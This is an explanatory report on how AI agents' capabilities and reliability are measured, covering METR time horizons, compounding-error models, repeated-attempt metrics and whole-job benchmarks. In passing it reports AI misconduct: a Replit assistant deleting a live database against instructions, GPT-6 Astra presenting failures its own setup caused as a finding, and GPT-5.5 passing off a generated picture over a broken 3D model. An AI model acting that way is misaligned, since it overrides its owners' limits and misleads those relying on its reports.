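METR updated the measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, and some work that is more open-ended. The Information reported that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

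A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means roughly tenfold growth a year. That is much faster than the original seven months, but slower than the 89 days that METR measured in January for models since 2024. So the reported figure is evidence that rapid growth continued, not that it sped up again. The increase from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to a 40-hour week is consistent with this rate, at almost three doublings in about ten months, although the tasks changed in between.

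In 2025, Kwa and colleagues calculated that the older trend would bring horizons of a working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the newer rate, horizons would grow from 40 hours to 167 in only about seven months. Such dates therefore depend heavily on the choice of trend line, particularly when the line extends beyond the tasks that anyone has timed.

### Designing tests and scoring arguments

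A week of unsupervised work includes many decisions that software can't score. In November, METR tested two kinds of judgement relevant to AI research by having models design new AI evaluations and score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

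Accounts of the first test differ. Faisal says that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This rating is compatible with the finding that none of the designs was useful, since a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that a researcher would want to use, but it is harder to reconcile with Faisal's account. If the ratings are as reported, models improved noticeably in a year but still produced no designs that METR's staff wanted to use.

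METR had seen a similar contrast in June. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, METR found that the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested another form of judgement. Experienced researchers scored proposals for AI safety research from 1 to 5, and the team used the scores to form 92 pairs in which the researchers preferred one proposal to the other. Claude Fable 5 agreed with their preference in 60% of pairs, while the team estimated that another human researcher would agree in 77%. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 percentage points either way, so the score is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. The human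 figure is not very high either, given that the team had kept the pairs on which researchers tended to agree.

No one can yet draw a trend line for AI's judgement like the one for software tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. A qualified person has to assess every result, and qualified people often disagree.

### Is every doubling the same size?

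METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. They used the results of 26 AI models to estimate the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks, and compared difficulty with human time. Longer tasks were harder overall, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

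This flaw is real, but it mainly affects older models. The estimates that changed most were for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, METR's curves and the new ones are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth. They did warn that the relationship between time and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks, which matters more because METR extended its measurements to much longer tasks a month later.

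Gregory Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) objects more broadly that test scores don't show how much better one model is than another. A model with a higher score is probably better at whatever the test measures, but one extra point might require a tiny improvement or an enormous one. Lewis argues that unless equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability, nobody can tell from test scores whether progress is speeding up or what the returns to scale are.

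This objection only partly applies to the time horizon, because an hour is a real unit. We can say that one model handles tasks twice as long as another does, but it doesn't follow that the model is twice as able. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, on a scale where each additional unit multiplies the odds of success on any task by the same factor. After rescaling, those abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly. The same results therefore show exponential growth in task length and roughly linear growth in ability. A company deciding which jobs to hand over to AI would care about task length. Someone asking whether AI research is speeding up needs a reason from outside the data to prefer one scale to the other.

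### Estimated times and failed attempts

The human times are less reliable than they appear in the chart. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR could not obtain valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst among the longest tasks, where METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31.

Even the measured times have biases. Suppose four people try a task, and two finish in six hours while the other two fail after ten. METR would record six hours, although the typical professional probably needs longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, and METR acknowledges this. METR thinks another bias probably makes its times too long, because the people it hired lacked the background knowledge that an expert would have in an ordinary job.

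*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for these uncertainties. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. An error affects the trend only if it grows or shrinks with task length. That could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

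### Beyond clean software tasks

METR notes that its tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and that an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy halves, with no sign of a plateau. The team still did not rule out much slower progress on the full range of a software engineer's work.

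METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields the method barely applies. Nguyen and Fithian note that the time a task takes humans poorly predicted whether AI would succeed at it, both in METR's study of video understanding and in a study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If short tasks are about as hard for AI as long ones, a horizon is little help in predicting which tasks AI can do.

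*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and found it useful for ranking models. It treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, dependent on the people and problems chosen. It seems right to treat METR's horizons the same way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's data suggest.

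### Release dates and model size

METR's trend line has only one predictor, the model's release date. Larger models, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better harnesses all contribute to the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian's curves don't include model size or training compute either. Neither analysis can show whether a larger model has a longer horizon than a smaller one released at the same time.

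On METR's enlarged collection of tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes, o3 about 2 hours and GPT-5 about 3.6 hours. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built all three on the same base model, the horizon grew about fortyfold without a larger pretraining run. That would fit poorly with the original version of the scaling claim, and better with the wider version, which also counts computation spent on reinforcement learning and on reasoning as scale.

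Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the much cheaper, presumably smaller, Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day in May 2025. In METR's original estimates, Opus had a horizon of 86 minutes and Sonnet 75, a difference well within the margins of error. One pair of models is weak evidence, especially since Anthropic does not publish their sizes. A better test would be to run METR's tasks on a family of models that differ mainly in size, such as the Qwen or Llama models that Epoch AI scored.

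## Why capable agents can still be unreliable

A long time horizon isn't enough to make an agent fit to work unsupervised. Its owner also needs to know where it will fail and how much damage those failures will do, and can't learn either from a success rate averaged over many tasks.

### A hundred steps without a mistake

Suppose repairing the web shop takes 100 actions, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Suppose also that a mistake on one action doesn't change the odds on the others, and that any mistake ruins the job. The chance of a correct repair is then 0.99^100, or 37%. If the agent gets each action right 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to 90%. To reach 99% for the whole job, it needs 99.99% on each action.

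Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data, with time in place of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

S is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and T is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, so its 50% horizon is one day rather than two.

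For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the formula gives an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours, a 90% horizon of 1.5 hours, a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of under a minute. Ord calculated that if all horizons doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the lag would be a little under two years.

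Ord judged that the model fitted the data roughly as well as METR's curve, even though it has only one adjustable number and METR's has two. If the model is right, tasks behave like chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### Why the measured 80% horizon is shorter

GPT-5 is a useful test case because its horizon was well within the range of METR's tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, gives METR's original estimates for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. From the 50% figure, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, so GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies. Kwa and colleagues also found that the 50% horizons of other models were 4 to 6 times their 80% horizons, while the half-life model predicts a ratio of about 3.

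A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this mismatch. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is then about 97 minutes, so the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 31 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, because failures on the hard tasks lower the average success rate even when tasks are short. Ord anticipated this effect in a footnote. It also fits GPT-5's all-or-nothing record on many tasks near its horizon.

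Nguyen and Fithian found that agents' success rates are nearly flat for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. This may also contribute to unreliability, because giving an agent a shorter task within that range does little to raise its chance of success.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

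S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model, and if k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was 0.37. With k at 0.6, the curve predicts an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for GPT-5, which is much closer to the measured 25 minutes than the half-life model's prediction. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

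| Required success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon with a falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 25% | 20 hours | 32 hours |

The revision helps the agent on tasks longer than its 50% horizon but hurts it on shorter ones, where an owner would want to rely on it. The 31-second figure is uncertain, though. METR's own curve fits slightly better, and Ord reports that it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher. The data can't show which curve is right, so Ord called these horizons "deeply uncertain".

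*Within-task hazards of AI agents* explains why the falling curve, which is fitted across many tasks, can't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape even if the failure rate stays constant or rises during each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. For all five leading models in METR's original data, these runs pointed to an average failure rate that rises during a task at least some of the time. That conclusion depends on some statistical assumptions and on the first steps of a long task being as easy as they would be in a short one.

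An experiment in the same study suggests that they may not be. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple sums. It got the first 24 steps all right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the chain continued to 48 steps. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When the model received the remaining steps as a new task, along with the correct value after step 24, its error rate returned to about that of a short chain. A long job may therefore go better in pieces, provided that someone or something checks each result.

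Controlled tests support a constant failure rate more strongly than METR's mixed collection of tasks does. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) used over 10,000 runs to compare three patterns of decline in success as tasks grew longer. A constant chance of failure at each step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed close to perfect up to a critical length and then dropped sharply. An agent's owner could not predict that drop from a spotless record on shorter tasks.

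### The same arithmetic as a case for scaling

Compounding errors are usually an argument against long autonomous work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the argument around. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with overall success rate s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% gives it the same chance of completing 693 steps. On a test of single steps, that gain of less than one percentage point could look like a sign that progress is nearly over, even though the agent can now handle tasks ten times as long with the same odds. If customers pay for the length of task an agent can finish, more spending on scale could be worthwhile even when scores on short tests barely move.

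Both arguments use the same curve. Sinha and colleagues emphasize how fast the horizon grows, while Ord emphasizes how short it is at high success rates. If the whole job must succeed 99% of the time, an agent that is 99% accurate per step can be trusted with one step, and an agent that is 99.9% accurate can be trusted with ten. The improvement is again tenfold, but from a much lower base.

The team also tested whether larger models stay accurate for longer when a task requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common words, each with a number. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tried four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three of Google's Gemma 3, without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, with 32 billion parameters,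 fell below 50% accuracy on the running total within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for significantly more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink as the models got bigger.

This is unusually direct evidence that size itself makes execution more reliable, although Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had so few sizes from each model family. The task was also artificial, and most agents now in use reason before they act.

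### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but in the experiment it fell as the turns went on. To find out why, the team altered the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which suggests that long inputs alone do some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the record rose, an effect the team called self-conditioning. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the way it has gone so far, so a history full of errors may make another error more likely.

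Self-conditioning, in which an agent's mistakes make later mistakes more likely, further lowers the odds of completing a long task. Suppose a slip lowers an agent's accuracy on later actions from 99% to 95%. Even if the slip itself does no damage, the chance of getting the next 50 actions all right falls from 61% to 8%. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning.

Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes, and could complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. These figures are for a 50% success rate. If GPT-5's accuracy per step were constant, it could complete only about 30 steps at a 99% success rate.

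Agents can complete long tasks more reliably if they correct their own mistakes. If an agent with 99% accuracy notices and repairs nine of every ten mistakes, only one action in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 actions rises from 37% to 90%. Error correction also weakens the half-life model's explanation, which assumes that a failed subtask usually ends the attempt.

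An agent can correct more of its mistakes when it can check more of its work. In the web shop example, a failing test reveals the broken invoice page, but no test covers discounted orders. The agent could look for such a gap itself, but if it broke the discounts because it misunderstood how they work, it may misjudge them again when it reviews its repair.

### Eight attempts at the same job

An average success rate of 50% could mean that an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks, or that every task is a coin toss. Researchers distinguish these cases with repeated attempts. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate is:

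pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task, its pass^2 is C(6, 2)/C(8, 2) = 15/28, or 54%. Researchers average these values over all the tasks in a test.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tests recent models on financial audit tasks over eight runs. The last column of the table shows how often each model would pass all eight if each run succeeded independently at the model's average rate.

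| Model | Passes one attempt | Passes all eight | Expected with independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | under 0.1% |

GPT-6 Astra has a much higher average score than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but there are fewer tasks that it passes every time. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same average, but only GLM-5.2 has a group of tasks it reliably passes. An owner choosing an unsupervised auditor by average score would miss both differences.

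Most of the models pass all eight attempts far more often than the last column predicts. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) treats such a large gap as a sign that the attempts are not independent, for instance because some tasks are harder than others. METR's data show the same pattern. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. This is partly good news for owners, because testing the agent in advance can reveal failures that recur on the same tasks.

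The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. Grok passed 20 tasks at least once but only one on all eight attempts. Claude Opus passed 17 at least once and six on all eight. Someone who can pick the best of eight results might prefer Grok, while someone who has to accept whatever result they get should prefer Opus. However, 25 tasks are too few to establish either ranking.

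### Fifteen models and twelve measures

Repeating a task is only one way to test an agent's reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way under the same conditions, and robust if it copes when conditions change. It is predictable if its stated confidence indicates when it will fail, and safe if the harm stays limited when it does.

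The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

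Twelve measures cover the four dimensions. The table summarises the main tests and how the results changed.

| Dimension | Test | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Little improvement, and smaller models often did as well or better |
| Robustness | Reword the instructions, change data formats, make tools fail | Most models already coped with faults and formats, while rewording still caused trouble for many |
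| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task | Stated confidence became more accurate on average, but picked out the failures better only on τ-bench |
| Safety | Have a model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Far fewer violations |

Overall reliability, an average of the first three dimensions, rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA's open-ended tasks leave more ways to fail. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability also improved less than their accuracy.

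Surprisingly, models that handled a broken tool well could fail when a customer reworded a request. The results on confidence matter even more for unsupervised work. If an agent is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, its confidence matches its overall accuracy but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

The overall score probably understates progress somewhat, partly because improvement on hard tasks can lower measured consistency. The measure of consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails a task in all five runs scores 1, the maximum. A better model that succeeds in three of the five scores 0.04, although any owner would prefer it. Robustness to broken tools was also near its maximum for most models, so it could do little to raise the overall score.

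The study has other limits. It used two tests, each with a single harness, and another model judged the safety violations. Leading models have also improved since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but they still seem inconsistent, since GPT-6 Astra fell from 44% to 13% on the audit tasks.

Two agents that sometimes fail can differ greatly in reliability even if they are equally accurate. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent capable enough never to fail would be reliable, but developers keep giving agents harder work as they improve, so more capable agents can still fail.

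### A ceiling that scale cannot raise

Other researchers have asked whether perfect reliability is possible at all. In July 2026, Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argued that many tasks have a ceiling that no model can exceed, whatever its size:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

X is everything the model sees, and Y is the output the user wants. H(Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain the output is before anyone sees X. I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty X removes. Suppose a user could want any of 1,024 equally likely report formats, which is 10 bits of uncertainty. If the instructions rule out all but two, they remove 9 bits, and R* is 0.9.

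In this example, even a perfect model would choose the right format only half the time, because the instructions don't determine the last choice. This is a ceiling, so an actual model could succeed less often.

Majumdar divides the gap below 1 into two parts. More context can close the first part, for instance if the owner names the preferred format or the agent looks up an old report. The second part is permanent because the right answer depends on taste and isn't fixed. Formal proofs and fully specified programs have neither gap, so their ceiling is 1. The ceiling for open-ended advice and creative writing is always below 1.

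The proof assumes that the model sees only X and cannot obtain the missing information. This fits a chatbot answering a single question better than an agent that can search files or ask its owner. Majumdar treats what such tools return as additional input, which raises the ceiling. The argument therefore counts against the idea that scale alone brings reliability, but a better harness could still make agents much more reliable.

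As evidence, Majumdar points out that top scores on most writing tests have levelled off well below full marks, while the mathematics tests that levelled off did so near 100%. Disagreement among graders could also produce this pattern. Missing information also doesn't explain most of the inconsistency in repeated runs. If an agent passes an audit task on four of eight attempts with the same documents each time, the documents probably contain what it needs.

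### A draft and a payment

Suppose the web shop's agent gets 1% of its work wrong. When it drafts replies to customers, an employee reads each draft and can correct a bad one in a minute or two, which costs perhaps a dollar. Mistakes add about one cent to the cost of each draft. When the agent sends refunds without review, the shop saves perhaps a dollar of an employee's time on each. But if a wrong refund costs $300 on average, counting the money, the complaints and the work of tracing it, mistakes cost $3 per refund. Skipping the review saves money only if the agent gets fewer than one refund in 300 wrong.

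In general, skipping review makes sense when the failure rate is below the saving from skipping it divided by the cost of a failure. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They think this is why coding assistants spread so widely despite their mistakes. Agents also mishandle payments; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench across all the models.

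An employee who dislikes a draft can also ask for another, so pass@k is a reasonable guide to the agent's value for drafting. The shop can't simply rerun a payment that has left the account, and it needs every payment to be right, which is closer to what pass^k measures.

Averages are a poor guide when a single failure can be ruinous. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an agent could behave well 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They cite an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Aviation regulators set a separate limit for catastrophic failures, aiming for no more than one in a billion flight hours.

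Showing that an agent rarely fails takes many tests. To be 95% sure that its agent gets fewer than one refund in 300 wrong, the shop would need about 900 test refunds in a row without an error, all similar to the cases the agent will handle in practice. For one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000. If the agent writes drafts for employees to read, the shop can gather this evidence during ordinary work, because each reading also tests the agent.

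## Tests on complete pieces of professional work

Since 2025, several research groups have tested AI by giving it a whole assignment and judging the result as a client or an employer would when deciding whether to accept it. These tests are relevant to the last two steps of the scaling narrative, because the system has to organise the job itself and nobody corrects it along the way.

### 240 freelance projects

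The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding a few dozen from other sources, they had 240. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work.

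*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, gives examples of the projects. One is a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another is an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments, which took 30 hours. The freelancers reported that the average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, while the median took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

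The researchers left out jobs that need physical work or conversations with a client, and jobs whose results nobody can judge by viewing files in a web browser, such as back-end programming. As a result, the collection leans towards design, video and other visual work, where models are weaker than at code and text.

Human graders compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They report that graders agreed more than 94% of the time. But nearly all the AI's work failed, so graders would often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of the work would agree 95% of the time.

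Only ten projects are public, which helps keep the rest out of training data but makes the index hard for outsiders to check. *Remote Labor Index*, a page in Epoch AI's catalogue of tests, lists the RLI's quality rating as "Not enough info".

### From six projects to 38

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 out of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later results, including those for three models tested for a July 2026 update. The table's last column converts the rates into whole projects.

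| System | Harness | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | Its own | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex with a critic, up to $50 a project | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code with a critic, up to $50 a project | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code with a critic, up to $150 a project | 15.8% | 38 |

Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both put Fable 5 at 16.1%. The Chinese news outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. At 16.1%, Fable 5 had completed 35 of those 218, and if it had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's page gives 15.8%, which equals 38 out of 240, so the testers probably finished the run later and accepted three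 more projects.

The harness changed as well as the models. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project and little useful software. In July, each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics chip when it needed one. A second agent acted as critic, opening the files, comparing them with the brief and sending the work back until it approved the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved the results, since agents tend to overrate their own work.

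The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore can't be attributed to better models alone. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 give a much fairer comparison, because both ran in Claude Code with the same tools and a critic. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. Its budget was three times as large, but it cost more per token, and the testers set both budgets high enough that most projects would finish without using them up. More time and software had not been enough on their own to produce the full rise. According to Brand and Burnham, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more programs.

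Even with its new record, Fable 5 may not save a client money. If it spent the full $150 limit on each of the 240 projects, each of the 38 accepted ones would cost about $950, compared with the freelancers' average price of $633. The true figure is lower because many projects cost less than the limit, but it excludes the time someone needs to find the good results among the rest.

### The faked bathroom

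Finding flaws in the work can take skill. One client wanted a floor plan of a flat and realistic pictures of its redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it.

The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to replace the human graders. The team adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four earlier systems matched the graders' 3.3%, then tried it on newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.3%. The team's explanation for the higher pass rates is that a proper check involves opening the files in professional software and using it well, the same skill the agents doing the projects lack. The judge still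 ranked the models in nearly the right order.

Models are getting better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task. But for now, better-looking work can be harder to supervise because the remaining faults take longer to find. Fable 5's version of a client's engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and this was only visible up close.

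Success rates on the projects were flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed, so the results do not support the usual assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

An employer can judge AI's work against the standard it applies to its own staff. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly, testing AI on them and repeating the test as models improve. Anson Ho, the researcher behind it, tested AI on tasks from his own job, and it failed all of them. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

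In October 2026 Epoch AI extended the idea to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Six models received roughly the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores AI output against a rubric listing the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the rubric on average. Epoch would be content to automate a task if the output met 100% of its rubric.

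Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because they would have rejected all of the results or sent them back for revision. The missing third can also be the hard part of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own setup had caused them. Even if the rest of the report was done well, someone who relied on it would have come away with a false belief about those models.

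Fable 5.1 also had trouble judging how much to include in a graphic. Epoch gave it many examples of the organisation's style, but the model included so much information that the chart's point was lost. Epoch's own designer produced a simple, clean one. In general, the leading models did well at coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to infer a pattern from examples or decide what mattered.

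Averages like this can make a model look close to success even when it completes few whole tasks. A model with an independent 65% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) found something similar with AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects whose source material includes thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements, but according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, it met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

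Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from Epoch's tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch has partly automated that work. Dropping tasks once AI can do them keeps the test difficult but hides some of the progress. The effect on the average is small here, since a twelfth task with full marks would have raised it from 65% to 68%. But if only unsolved tasks remain, AI's failure to do them is weak evidence of how many tasks it has taken over.

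Epoch repeated the exercise on 17 November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This result is a warning against inferring fitness for work from a general index. The pass-or-fail standard is a crude measure of progress, because a model that improves from 65% to 95% of the rubric still fails.

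### Who grades, and what the AI receives

OpenAI's GDPval looks far more favourable to AI. It covers 44 occupations, and the professionals who helped design its tasks had 14 years' experience on average, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. One task is to use a spreadsheet of prices to prepare a quote for a medical equipment buyer. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The table compares both with the RLI and Epoch's test, using Brand and Burnham's figures for the February scores.

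| Test | Average human time | Who grades | Material supplied | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | 29 hours | People, against a professional's work | Only what the job needs | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Epoch's own tasks | Not published as an average | Epoch, against its standard for staff | About what a new employee gets | 65% of the rubric (October 2026) |
| GDPval | 7 hours | Experts, against a professional's work | Only what the job needs | 74% (February 2026) |
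| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | An AI, against a rubric | Much more than the job needs | 30% (February 2026) |

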